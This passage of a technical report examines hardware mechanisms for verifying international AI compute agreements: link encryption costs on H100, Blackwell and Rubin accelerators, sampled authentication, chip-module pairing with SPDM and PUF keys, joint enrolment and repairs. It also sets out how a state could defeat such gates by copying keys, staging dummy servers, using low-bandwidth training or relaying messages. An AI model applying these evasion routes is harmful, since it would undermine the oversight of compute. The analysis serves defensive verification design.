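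Sharing keys makes a compromised module more dangerous. Someone who extracted the keys from B's module would have *K*<sub>A</sub> and *K*<sub>C</sub>, and could use them to read everything A and C sent and to forge messages from A to C. To limit forgery, Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally use its private key to sign a fingerprint of the data it has sent. C could compare the fingerprint with what it received, though the comparison has to allow for messages lost in transit.

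The encryption method, AES-GCM, also uses nonces, and repeating even one under the same key could help an attacker work out that key. A module that restarts may have lost track of the nonces it has used, so it should generate a new session key.

### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost by counting operations. AES with a 256-bit key processes data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of an accelerator's computing power that encryption would need is therefore

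share = bandwidth × 75 ÷ operations per second.

An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. The paper's line for PCIe, the connection to the network card, mistakenly lists a bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, but its result of 0.5 percent is correct for 128 GB/s.

Hashrate Index lists the new Rubin accelerator's bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second over scale-up links, 22 terabytes per second for memory, and 1.6 terabits (200 GB) per second for the network. It lists the training speed as 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second. The Rubin figures below count each four-bit operation as half an eight-bit operation.

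| Traffic to encrypt | H100 bandwidth | H100 share | Rubin bandwidth | Rubin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (PCIe on the H100) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 200 GB/s | 0.09% |
| Scale-up links | 900 GB/s | 3.4% | 3,600 GB/s | 1.5% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% | 22,000 GB/s | 9.4% |

Encryption now takes a smaller share of an accelerator's computing power, because computing power has grown faster than bandwidth. But these shares are only a rough guide to the extra silicon and power required. Most of an accelerator's arithmetic circuits are designed for matrix multiplication and are little use for AES, so a manufacturer would add dedicated encryption circuits. These circuits could do most of the AES work before the data arrived, adding very little delay.

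Measurements on Blackwell show a larger slowdown in training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on a server with eight B200 accelerators. When confidential computing is on, the accelerators encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink.

| Measurement | Effect of confidential computing |
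|---|---|
| NVLink bandwidth, using dedicated copying circuits | 11 to 12% lower |
| NVLink bandwidth, using the accelerator's main processors | 18% lower |
| Delay for a small write to another accelerator | 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7 |
| Training step with 16-bit numbers, 41-billion-parameter model | 13% longer |
| Training step with 8-bit numbers, same model | 24% longer |
| Serving a large model, well configured | About 1.5% slower on four accelerators, 3% on eight |

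Asad and Grunseid also put the loss at about 10 percent for collective operations, in which all the accelerators combine or exchange data. However, the bandwidths they report imply losses of 16 and 13 percent for the two operations they tested.

They attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between accelerators. Serving a finished model (inference) slows less, and NVIDIA similarly reports up to 98 percent of normal performance for it. Other parts of confidential computing can also reduce speed. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that inference on the older H100 lost 4 to 8 percent of its speed.

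Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy regulations and 20 percent with strong support from top leadership. By that standard, an 11 to 13 percent slowdown in 16-bit training would be too much for ordinary regulation but probably acceptable under a treaty that governments cared about.

Training across several servers would probably slow down much more, though Asad and Grunseid did not test this. With confidential computing on, the network card can't read the accelerator's memory directly, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s on the encrypted path between an accelerator and its CPU, a tenth of what the fastest network cards in Blackwell racks can carry. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found a similar limit of about 11 GB/s on a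 newer B300, and between 34 and 40 GB/s when many processes transferred data at once. An emerging standard called TDISP could bring the network card inside the protected system, so that data would no longer have to pass through the CPUs, but the machine Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

VentureBeat reports that Rubin's rack-wide protection encrypts every connection among the 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. No one appears to have published measurements of how much the encryption slows training.

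### Checking a random sample of the traffic

A module that can't keep up with full encryption could check a sample of the data instead. In the version Petrie and Aarne describe, the sender and recipient share a secret key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication tag. The other blocks carry fake tags that an attacker can't distinguish from genuine ones. The recipient then checks a random selection of the genuine tags.

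If the recipient checks a fraction *q* of all blocks, and an attacker alters *m* blocks without knowing which ones the recipient will check, the chance that every altered block passes is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

| Altered blocks | Chance of escaping detection, 1% checked | Chance of escaping detection, 0.1% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
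| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

Sampling is therefore very good at catching large-scale cheating. An operator who hid a 2.5 GB model update in approved traffic would have to alter about 610,000 blocks of 4 kilobytes each. A recipient that checked one block in 10,000 would check about 61 of the altered blocks on average, so it would almost certainly detect the cheating.

The same check would miss a single altered block 99.99 percent of the time, and altering one block might be enough to falsify a count of operations. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest always authenticating the most important messages.

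The formula assumes that the recipient chooses each block independently. But in the example, the sender skips a random number of blocks, from 0 to 2*N*, before each genuine tag. Any run of 2*N* + 1 blocks therefore contains at least one genuine tag, which makes long alterations slightly more likely to be detected than the formula suggests. The choices also have to stay secret, so the authentication circuit should run all the time. Otherwise, its power consumption could reveal which tags are genuine. A module should also vary its response to a failed check, so that attackers can't use the response to find out which blocks it examines.

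Sampling can help detect tampering, but it can't stop an excluded accelerator from reading the data, because it leaves the data unencrypted.

### Where the encrypted link has to end

An interlock in the network card encrypts data only between one card and another, so the data travels unencrypted between each card and its accelerator. An unmodified accelerator will exchange data with any compatible network card. In the four-accelerator example, the operator could therefore replace all four interlock cards with ordinary ones, and A, B, C and D could then train together without anyone's approval.

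To keep the operator from swapping the card, the encrypted link must end either inside the accelerator, which must also reject unencrypted data, or inside a sealed boundary that contains both the accelerator and its module. The second option works only while the boundary is intact. With either option, the operator must not be able to obtain the private key that unlocks the session keys.

Blackwell accelerators already have on-chip circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but the operator can turn them off. Asad and Grunseid did so for their comparison by changing a setting on each accelerator. The operator also manages the groups of accelerators that can communicate with each other. Yin and Wang divided the eight accelerators of a B300 server into protected groups, which could have one, two, four or eight members. These groups don't reliably limit cluster size, because the operator's own software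 sets them up. Attestation doesn't cover that software or the routes it programs into the switches, so an inspector who relied on attestation could not confirm which accelerators were connected.

NVIDIA could perhaps turn these circuits into a gate by signing firmware that always encrypts the links and accepts session keys only with a module's approval. That might not require new silicon, but the gate would again depend on NVIDIA's signing key.

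An interlock in the network card also does not cover the scale-up links. Inside a Rubin rack, these links can carry 260 terabytes per second, according to Converge Digest. That is at least nine times what the rack's network cards can carry. Withholding keys on the scale-out network would therefore leave each rack able to work as a single machine.

At the training speed that Hashrate Index lists, one rack of 72 accelerators can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁸ four-bit operations per second. If each counts as half an eight-bit operation, the rack has about 4 percent of the peak capacity of the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3. It would need more than three years to repeat that 54-day run, assuming it used its capacity equally well. But it could train smaller models, modify existing ones or run very large ones. An interlock in the network card might therefore limit the largest training runs, but it couldn't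 enforce a limit low enough to cover what a single rack can do.

### Training that needs little communication

In conventional training, the copies of a model exchange gradients after every step. A method called DiLoCo lets the copies train separately for many steps before combining their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest form, developed at Google, in which the copies don't wait for one another. The model is split into 24 parts, and each copy sends one part per step to a central program, which merges the updates and returns the result while training continues.

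This greatly reduces the bandwidth required. Douillard and colleagues simulated the training of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers, with steps lasting one second. Conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second to spend 95 percent of the time computing. Their method needed 3.3, or 0.84 when it compressed the updates to four bits per value. In a separate test on a smaller model, this compression caused almost no loss of quality.

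They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of accelerators in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as in a single data center, while conventional training over the same connections was more than 10 times slower. Those connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Google DeepMind, 2026), while a single network card in a GB300 rack can carry 800.

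The evidence on quality comes from models much smaller than those at the frontier. Douillard and colleagues matched conventional training on dense models of up to 9 billion parameters, apart from slightly lower average scores on image tasks. They expect the method to compare better as models grow. Other researchers are reducing the waiting time further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact agreement between the copies with approximate agreement and tolerates failed connections better, but was tested only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

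These methods weaken proposals that rely on slow connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes groups of accelerators (128, for instance) with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside, which could carry text from a finished model but not training gradients. The paper describes this as feasible with minor changes to existing technology and without access to the operator's code.

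How slow the connection must be to prevent training depends on the model's size. A group of accelerators that produced a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes each, would send about 0.03 gigabits per second. In the same Google simulations, a 5-billion-parameter model with five-second steps and compressed updates could keep accelerators busy half the time with only 0.05 gigabits per second. A limit slightly above what is needed to send text would therefore slow this training but not prevent it. If the requirement grows in proportion to model size, a 405-billion-parameter model would need about 4 gigabits per second to keep its accelerators busy half the time. The same limit would leave them idle almost all the time, unless developers found a way to communicate even less. Very strict limits may therefore still be effective for the largest models.

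Withholding keys works at any connection speed, but only if the gate covers every route by which data can leave the accelerators. When training needed hundreds of gigabits per second, an operator had little choice but to use the scale-out network. If training needs only a few gigabits per second, the operator could use the storage network, the management network or an ordinary internet connection instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 accelerators could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers.

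Blocking only some of the accelerators also becomes less effective. Conventional training stalls when one accelerator drops out, but in the Google system the other groups of accelerators keep training. Douillard and colleagues simulated a run on 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, and the system used 88 percent of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that could adjust to failures. Different groups can use different generations of chips, so a state could combine older accelerators that have no modules with newer ones whose modules it has removed or bypassed.

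However, each group still has to hold a complete copy of the model and train it with fast links between its own accelerators. For a frontier model, each group probably needs at least a rack of accelerators. Low-communication training therefore still requires the scale-up links, which an interlock in the network card doesn't control.

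## Pairing one module with one chip

A lasting gate, whether it withholds power, a licence or a session key, works only if the accelerator can recognise its own module. In a paired system, each device holds its own private key and the other's public key, and rejects any other device.

The accelerator authenticates the module so that it won't run with a substitute, and the module authenticates the accelerator so that its records describe the right chip. An overt adversary would want the module's private key, which would let its accelerators run without their modules. A covert adversary might prefer the accelerator's key, because an impostor could use it to pose as the accelerator, and the module could then sign clean records for the real chip without ever examining it.

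### A mutual authentication protocol

The protocol below uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two devices agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper hears every message. Each device picks a temporary secret number and sends a public number computed from it. For example, suppose both devices compute powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The accelerator picks 6 and sends 8, and the module picks 15 and sends 19. The accelerator then computes 19⁶ and the module computes 8¹⁵, and both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper can't find the secret.

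1. The accelerator sends its certificate (a signed statement that links a public key to a device), a nonce and its temporary public number.
2. The module checks that the certificate contains the key it has on record for its partner. It replies with its own certificate, nonce and temporary public number. It also signs both identities, both nonces and both temporary numbers.
3. The accelerator checks the module's key against its own record and verifies the signature. It signs the same items, with a label showing that this is the accelerator's signature. It then computes the session key and uses it to add a keyed checksum of the whole conversation.
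4. The module verifies the signature, computes the same session key and checks the checksum. It returns a checksum of its own.
5. Both devices erase their temporary secrets. They encrypt, authenticate and number every later message, including licence requests and measurements.

| Element left out | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Certificate or stored public key | Any device with a key pair can pose as the partner |
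| Check for one particular partner | Any genuine module works, including one that should be in another rack |
| The accelerator's fresh values | The accelerator may accept a recording of its module |
| The module's fresh values | The module may accept a recording of an accelerator that has gone |
| Identities in the signed messages | The devices can share a key but disagree about who their partner is |
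| Final checksums | A device may finish without knowing whether its partner has the same key |
| Temporary secrets | Someone who later steals a private key may be able to read old recordings |
| Session key | Someone can wait for the devices to authenticate and then alter what they send |

If a key exchange leaves out the identities, one party can be wrong about whom it shares a key with. Krawczyk's *SIGMA* retells an example in which a customer and a bank share a secret key, but the bank believes it shares the key with someone else. When the customer sends electronic money, the bank credits that other person's account, even though that person never learns the key. A module that made the same mistake could record one accelerator's work under another's name.

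Whitfield Diffie, Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener discovered this problem and designed a protocol to fix it, but Krawczyk showed that their protocol could still fail in some settings. A checksum proves that someone knows the session key, but not who. A protocol can prevent the problem by having each signature cover the recipient's identity, or by having a checksum made with the session key cover the sender's identity. Krawczyk's design became the basis of IKE, which sets up keys for encrypted internet connections. A treaty body would do better to adopt a protocol that cryptographers have analysed than to write a new one.

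Some properties that Krawczyk treats as optional matter more for a gate. Two devices can exchange a key securely without either proving that it was switched on at the time, but an accelerator needs that proof whenever it renews its permission to run. Krawczyk also says that signing the partner's identity harms privacy, because the signature can later prove to outsiders that the two devices communicated, but inspectors would probably welcome that evidence.

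The protocol proves that the right module answered, but not that it is beside the accelerator, since someone could relay the messages from elsewhere.

### SPDM, the industry standard

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) already provides most of this protocol. It lets computer components identify one another, report their firmware and agree on session keys. The *SPDM Specification*, published by the industry association DMTF, reached version 1.4.0 in May 2025 and lists contributors from NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Google and Alibaba. It became an international standard in February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). SPDM supports the Chinese signature method SM2 alongside American standards, and several quantum-resistant algorithms.

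In SPDM, the device that starts the exchange is the requester and the other is the responder. They first agree on a version and a set of algorithms. The requester then sends a KEY_EXCHANGE message with 32 random bytes and a temporary public key. The responder replies with its own values and a signature that also covers the earlier negotiation, so nobody can secretly steer the devices toward a weaker algorithm. The requester's FINISH contains a checksum and, if both sides authenticate, the requester's signature. The responder's FINISH_RSP completes the exchange.

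SPDM leaves several choices open, and a pairing scheme would have to settle them:

- Authenticating the requester is optional, so the scheme has to require it. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) notes that since version 1.2 the standard has advised doing this while setting up a session, and that it has deprecated the older method.
- A manufacturer can load the partner's public key in a trusted setting instead of relying on certificates. This suits pairing well, because each device needs to recognise only one partner.
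- The responder can set a heartbeat interval of up to 255 seconds, so the devices can discover a lost connection within minutes.
- The requester can insist that a session end when the responder's firmware changes, which forces the two to authenticate again.

However, SPDM only ends the session. The accelerator keeps working unless its firmware or circuits make it stop.

The exchange itself takes little time. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, measured start-up times of tens of milliseconds on a virtual device. At 50 milliseconds, an hourly exchange would take about 0.0014 percent of an accelerator's time, even if all work stopped during it. But encrypting bulk data on a virtual hard drive slowed long sequential reads and writes by several orders of magnitude. SPDM is therefore better suited to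 licences and control messages than to the accelerator's main data.

NVIDIA's confidential computing already includes a limited form of pairing. The accelerator uses SPDM to agree on keys with a protected environment on the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that the accelerator releases its session keys only after the attestation chain is verified. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) adds that the system can't operate without a matching protected environment, such as Intel's or AMD's. But the owner can turn confidential computing off and use the accelerator normally.

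### Where the chip's secret comes from

The protocol assumes that nobody outside the chip knows its private key. How reasonable that is depends on where the key comes from.

| Source of the secret | What remains on the chip without power | Who else might know it | Main practical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key written into fuses at the factory | The key itself | The factory, and anyone who obtains its records | Other parties can't tell whether a copy exists |
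| Key generated on the die | The key, in fuses or protected memory | Nobody, if the chip works as described | A faulty or rigged random-number source |
| Physically unclonable function (PUF) | Data for correcting errors | Anyone who read the raw pattern before the chip blocked access | Readings that change with temperature and age |

*Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware* (Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues, 2019) describes a working example of a device that generates its own key, built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. A trusted start-up program generates a key pair on the FPGA, signs the first configuration with the private key, and stores that key where only the FPGA can reach it. The program then sets the start-up check to accept only configurations signed with that key. After that, even the manufacturer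 can't load a different configuration directly.

They chose this approach because companies often fail to keep keys secret and governments can order companies to hand them over. But they assume the manufacturer is honest when it makes the device and generates the keys, and becomes untrustworthy only later. A rival state can't assume that. The manufacturer could build in a source of numbers that look random but that it can predict. Having each state contribute its own secret random bits would reduce this risk, if the chip actually used them. Inspectors would still have to examine the circuits, using the combination of checks that Ilhan and colleagues recommend.

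### Turning memory cells into a stable key

A PUF gets its secret from small manufacturing differences. The most common kind uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most chips. Each SRAM cell contains two circuits that drive each other to opposite values, and a slight mismatch between them usually decides whether the cell starts as 0 or 1. Thousands of cells therefore produce a start-up pattern specific to one chip.

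A few cells are almost evenly balanced and change from one start to the next. Since a single wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless, the chip has to correct these errors:

1. During enrolment, the chip loses power completely, starts again and reads its cells.
2. It combines this reading with an error-correcting code to produce helper data, which it stores. It then erases the reading.
3. At each later start, it reads the cells again and uses the helper data to recover the original result.
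4. It passes the result through a hash function to produce a key, then overwrites the cells so that other software can't read the pattern.

An ordinary reset may leave the memory powered, in which case no new start-up pattern appears. An accelerator with this kind of PUF would have to cut power to that memory each time it needed to recover the key.

The published error rates come from small, inexpensive chips:

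| Experiment | Conditions | Share of bits that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* | 28 microcontrollers of two types, at 10 to 50 °C | 3.9 to 7.7% on average, 11.4% at worst |
| Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* | 16 microcontrollers, restarted for two years at room temperature | 2.49% at first, 2.97% after two years |
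| *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) | Only the most stable cells, including tests at 40 to 80 °C and after five hours of use | 1 to 1.7% |

Different chips are easy to tell apart. In the two-year test, the patterns of any two chips differed in about 47 percent of their bits. Wang and colleagues, who worked for a company that sells PUF technology, say that codes can correct error rates of up to 25 percent.

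In the simplest code, a group of 25 cells stores each key bit and the chip takes a majority vote, so a 128-bit key needs 3,200 cells. If each cell is wrong 7.7 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chip fails to recover its key about once in a million starts. At 11.4 percent, it fails about once in 10,000 starts, so if 100,000 accelerators restarted, around ten would fail to recover their keys.

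This code is safe only if 0s and 1s are about equally common. On the chips in the two-year test, about 63 percent of cells started as 1. With that imbalance, someone who read the helper data could guess each key bit correctly about nine times in ten. A practical design has to remove the imbalance first or use a different code. The choice of code also affects reliability. *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* (2019) reports an average error of 0.2 percent in the recovered key with one method and 12.5 percent with another.

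An accelerator has much smaller transistors than these microcontrollers and may restart while still hot. Zeinzinger and colleagues explain that the error rate depends on the difference in temperature between enrolment and the later start. An accelerator's manufacturer would therefore have to measure the error rates on its own chips.

### PUFs with one response or many

An SRAM PUF has essentially one response, which stays inside the chip and produces a key. Other PUFs accept a huge number of challenges and give a different response to each. In one common design, two electrical signals travel along paths that the challenge selects, and the response depends on which signal arrives first. A verifier could record some challenges and responses in advance and later use them to identify the chip without conventional cryptography.

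The responses are vulnerable because they follow a pattern. Researchers have trained machine-learning models on samples of challenges and responses from many of these designs, and the models accurately predicted new responses. An attacker generally needs more samples to model a more complex circuit, but such circuits also tend to give less reliable responses. An operator who controls the connection between an accelerator and its module could collect samples for years.

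Recorded responses are also poorly suited to cooperation between rival states. Each state would need a secret table of responses, and anyone who stole a table could use it to impersonate the chips. With an SRAM PUF that produces an ordinary signing key, both states can share the public keys freely, and an eavesdropper sees only signatures. PUFs in the walls of an enclosure are instead used to detect damage.

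### A chip maker that knows the keys can impersonate its chips

A signature shows only that someone used the private key. If the manufacturer wrote that key into the fuses and kept a copy, it could run a program on an ordinary computer that answered every challenge as the chip would. The verifier would see a valid certificate, a fresh nonce and a correct signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a related warning that whoever extracts a chip's private key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

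A manufacturer can misuse its certificates even if it has no copies of its chips' keys. Attestation depends on trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, so whoever controls the top of that hierarchy can generate a new key and certify it as belonging to an accelerator that does not exist.

A jointly kept register of public keys would expose invented accelerators, because their keys would not be on the list. It would not help against a manufacturer with copies of genuine private keys, since the signatures would match the register. Each accelerator should therefore generate a new key on the die during enrolment, with both states present, and use only that key for pairing. The factory key could still help show where the chip came from. The module should also generate a new key during enrolment, so that its manufacturer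 does not know the key either.

### Enrolling accelerators and modules

No one appears to have published a detailed procedure for rival states to jointly enrol accelerators. The states would first have to count the accelerators, either by inspecting data centers or by monitoring chip factories, because any accelerator missing from the register would have no paired module, however good the protocol is.

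Enrolment could take place in the data center, in a room without outside network connections. The operator's technicians would handle the hardware, while a team from each state watched and recorded the results on its own equipment. The manufacturers could send engineers to deal with faults, but they would not keep the register.

1. The teams choose modules at random from jointly sealed boxes. They send some for destructive examination and use the rest. Petrie and Aarne note that parts added after manufacture may need extra supply-chain security, so the boxes should stay sealed from the factory onward.
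2. The teams check each accelerator's serial number and firmware against the approved lists.
3. The accelerator and module each generate a key pair and display the public key.
4. Each team sends both devices a fresh nonce and verifies their signatures. This proves that each device holds the private key that matches its public key. Without such a check, someone could register another device's public key, which is one of the weaknesses that Krawczyk describes.
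5. Each device stores its partner's public key and blocks further changes. The two then run the full authentication protocol.
6. The teams test the gate by disconnecting the module and confirming that the accelerator stops on time.
7. Both teams sign a register entry containing the serial numbers, public keys, firmware hashes, location and date.

Each state keeps its own copy of the register. To compare copies, the teams hash every entry, then combine the hashes in pairs until one remains. If both states get the same final hash, their registers match. If not, they can compare the intermediate hashes to locate a disagreement, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 entries. They should also check that no key or serial number appears twice.

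A thief can't use a device's public key to impersonate it, but the register would reveal where a country keeps its accelerators. The country could give its rival only hashes of the sensitive entries, adding random data to each entry before hashing to prevent guessing, and reveal individual entries during inspections.

If enrolling each module and chip pair took five minutes, ten crews would need about 21 working weeks to enrol 100,000 accelerators. Enrolling a whole rack at once would be much faster, although each accelerator would still need its own entry and tests.

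### Re-pairing after a repair

Repairs are a legitimate reason to break a pair. If 5 percent of 100,000 accelerators needed a repair each year, there would be about 14 repairs a day, too many for inspectors to treat each as a special event. An operator could report a working accelerator as broken, send it to a secret site and enrol its replacement. Or the operator could claim that a module had failed and replace it with one whose key the operator knew.

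The re-pairing procedure therefore has to account for the old part as carefully as the new one:

1. The operator reports the fault, and both states mark the pair as suspended. The module stops issuing licences if it still works.
2. Inspectors collect the faulty part. If it can still sign, they challenge it to confirm its identity. Otherwise they compare its serial number and physical features with photographs taken during enrolment.
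3. The operator takes a replacement from a jointly sealed stock of spares whose keys are already in the register.
4. Both states sign an order that names the old part, the replacement and the device that remains in service. The order also has an expiry date and a number higher than that of any earlier order.
5. The remaining device verifies both signatures, erases its old partner's key and stores the new one. The new pair then runs the full authentication protocol and the disconnection test.
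6. The states add a new entry to the register without deleting the old one, and compare hashes again.
7. Inspectors watch the destruction of the faulty part, or seal it until they can.

Inspectors could visit weekly and handle repairs in batches, so broken accelerators would wait a few days. They should also compare failure rates between sites, because an unusually high rate could be a sign of diversion.

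Whoever can authorise a new module can defeat the gate, so a re-pairing order must be protected as strongly as the licence keys. SPDM's SET_CERTIFICATE command changes a device's installed certificates, so a pairing scheme would have to prevent the operator or manufacturer from using it alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different types of update could require approval from different parties, and re-pairing could be one such type. But anyone holding the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could override this rule too.

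A stricter design would forbid re-pairing and retire the accelerator when its module failed. If 1 percent of modules failed each year, the owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose 1,000 working ones a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. Enrolling two modules with each accelerator at the start would avoid most of these losses, but an attacker would then need the key from only one of the two modules.

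## Detecting swapped, cloned and relayed modules

Suppose a state has registered 10,000 accelerators at a declared site, each with its own paired module. It also runs a site 100 km away, hidden from inspectors, where it wants to do forbidden work while the declared site's records stay clean. Let A be a registered accelerator, M its module, and H an unregistered accelerator at the hidden site. The state could move M to H or copy M. It could also take A to the hidden site and relay M's replies to it from the declared site, or leave A idle beside M while H does the work.

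### Moving or copying a module

If the state unplugs M and connects it to H, M will not issue licences or sign records for H, because pairing restricts it to A. An unmodified H would still run, but without any records from M.

The state can get around this by moving A and M together, because the pairing between them stays intact. The only sign of the move is then the empty place at the declared site, which the state may fill with a dummy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges a scheme that staged non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip prove its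 identity cryptographically. They also propose asking owners to hand in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. That deadline makes sense for chips smuggled abroad, but it is too long here, because a state could bring A back from 100 km away in an afternoon.

Copying M requires its private key. Only A accepts that key, so the state would take A to the hidden site and use a copy of M to approve A's work there. The real M would detect that A was missing, so the state would also need a second copy at the declared site to sign false records. Pairing doesn't prevent this, because each copy passes every test that M would pass. The defence is a key that nobody can extract, or one that M erases under attack.

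A's key needs the same protection, since a decoy holding it could answer for A at the declared site. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising accelerators by small physical differences instead of keys. Their program makes an accelerator's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier sends a seed that changes the race, so replaying an earlier answer fails. In a test on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right accelerator 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

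However, the verifier has to record the answers in advance. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the test used eight recorded runs per seed. At that rate, recording enough seeds for daily checks over five years would take almost 12 hours per accelerator. Tee and Happel also say that the method is secure only if an adversary can't simulate the chip quickly enough, which they haven't established.

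### Noticing that two devices share an identity

A verifier can sometimes detect copies without knowing how the state made them. Suppose a device uses M's key to answer a challenge from a server at the declared site within 0.2 milliseconds, so it is at most 30 km away. If, a minute later, the same key is used to answer a server 100 km from the first just as quickly, two devices must be using the key.

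The records may also show more work than one accelerator could do. An H100 can perform at most about 1.7 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations per day. If the records for one H100 add up to 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations in a day, at least two accelerators must have done the work.

Counters provide a more sensitive test. Suppose M numbers its licences, and each lets A run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. If M has issued 40 licences by the time of an inspection but A has run for 55 × 10¹⁵ cycles, at least 15 licences must have come from elsewhere, assuming the state can't alter A's count. If A has run for only 20 × 10¹⁵ cycles, the state may be saving up running time. Petrie and Aarne suggest reducing this risk with usage reports.

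Each signed report could also contain a hash of the previous one. Two copies of a module operating independently would then produce different reports with the same sequence number, and anyone who obtained both could prove the duplication. Inspectors could also remove a module and switch it off for a day. Nobody should be able to respond using its identity during that time.

These tests work well against a smuggler who sells many devices with the same identity, but a careful state is harder to catch. Its hidden copy only has to answer A and never contacts the verifier. The state could also keep the declared workload plausible. The counters would reveal the copy only if inspectors eventually obtained A or reliable evidence of how much it had run.

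### Why authentication doesn't stop relaying

A relay attack needs no stolen key. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) traces the idea to a puzzle that John Conway posed in 1976, in which a little girl can hold her own against a chess grandmaster by post if she plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other. In 1987, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio pointed out that the same trick works against authentication protocols, and thieves have since used it on wireless car keys.

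In the example, the state moves A to the hidden site, leaves M at the declared site and connects them by optical fibre. A sends a nonce, M signs it, and the fibre carries the signature back. Both devices are genuine and every message arrives unaltered, so the pairing protocol succeeds. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the state can relay the messages without reading them. Any sensors attached to M now measure whatever is next to it at the declared site instead of A.

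*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes earlier work that distinguishes *existence checking*, which establishes that some genuine device answered, from *residence checking*, which establishes that the device is inside the machine in question. Ordinary attestation provides only existence checking.

### Measuring distance by time

The usual defence is *distance bounding*, which Brands and Chaum introduced in 1994, according to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026). One device sends a challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the other device can be no farther away than

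*d* = *c* × (*t*<sub>round trip</sub> − *t*<sub>processing</sub>) ÷ 2,

where *c* is the speed of light and *t*<sub>processing</sub> is the shortest time in which the other device could have computed its reply. Light covers 30 cm in a nanosecond, but the signal has to go there and back, so each nanosecond of unexplained delay allows 15 cm of distance.

| Unexplained round-trip delay | Distance it allows | What the check could rule out |
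|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | A module elsewhere in the tray |
| 100 nanoseconds | 15 m | A module in a distant part of the hall |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | A module in another building, if it is far enough away |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | A module in a distant region, but not at the hidden site |

The reply must also prove who sent it, because a data center may have thousands of similar modules within range. A signature would do this, but it takes too long to compute. A well-known protocol by Hancke and Kuhn avoids the problem by doing the slow cryptography beforehand:

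1. A and M exchange nonces. Each combines them with a secret key that the two devices share, and computes the same two lists of random-looking bits.
2. A starts a clock and sends M one random bit.
3. M immediately returns the next bit from the first list if it received a 0, or from the second list if it received a 1.
4. A stops the clock and checks both the bit and the time. The devices repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

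A relay that waits for M's answer will be late. It could guess A's challenges and question M in advance, but it would guess wrong half the time and then have to guess the answer too. It therefore has a three in four chance of passing each round, and about a one in 100 million chance of passing 64 rounds.

*Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) notes that distance bounding began with wired systems, so it should in principle suit a module and an accelerator on one board. The difficulty is that M's reply may pass through buffers, switches and firmware, whose delays can vary. A has to accept the slowest honest reply, so a relay can go undetected if a faster reply makes up for the delay it adds. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) points out that distance-bounding protocols tolerate errors of only several nanoseconds, while signing time varies far more. It adds that every device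 would need special timing hardware, securely wired to its root of trust.

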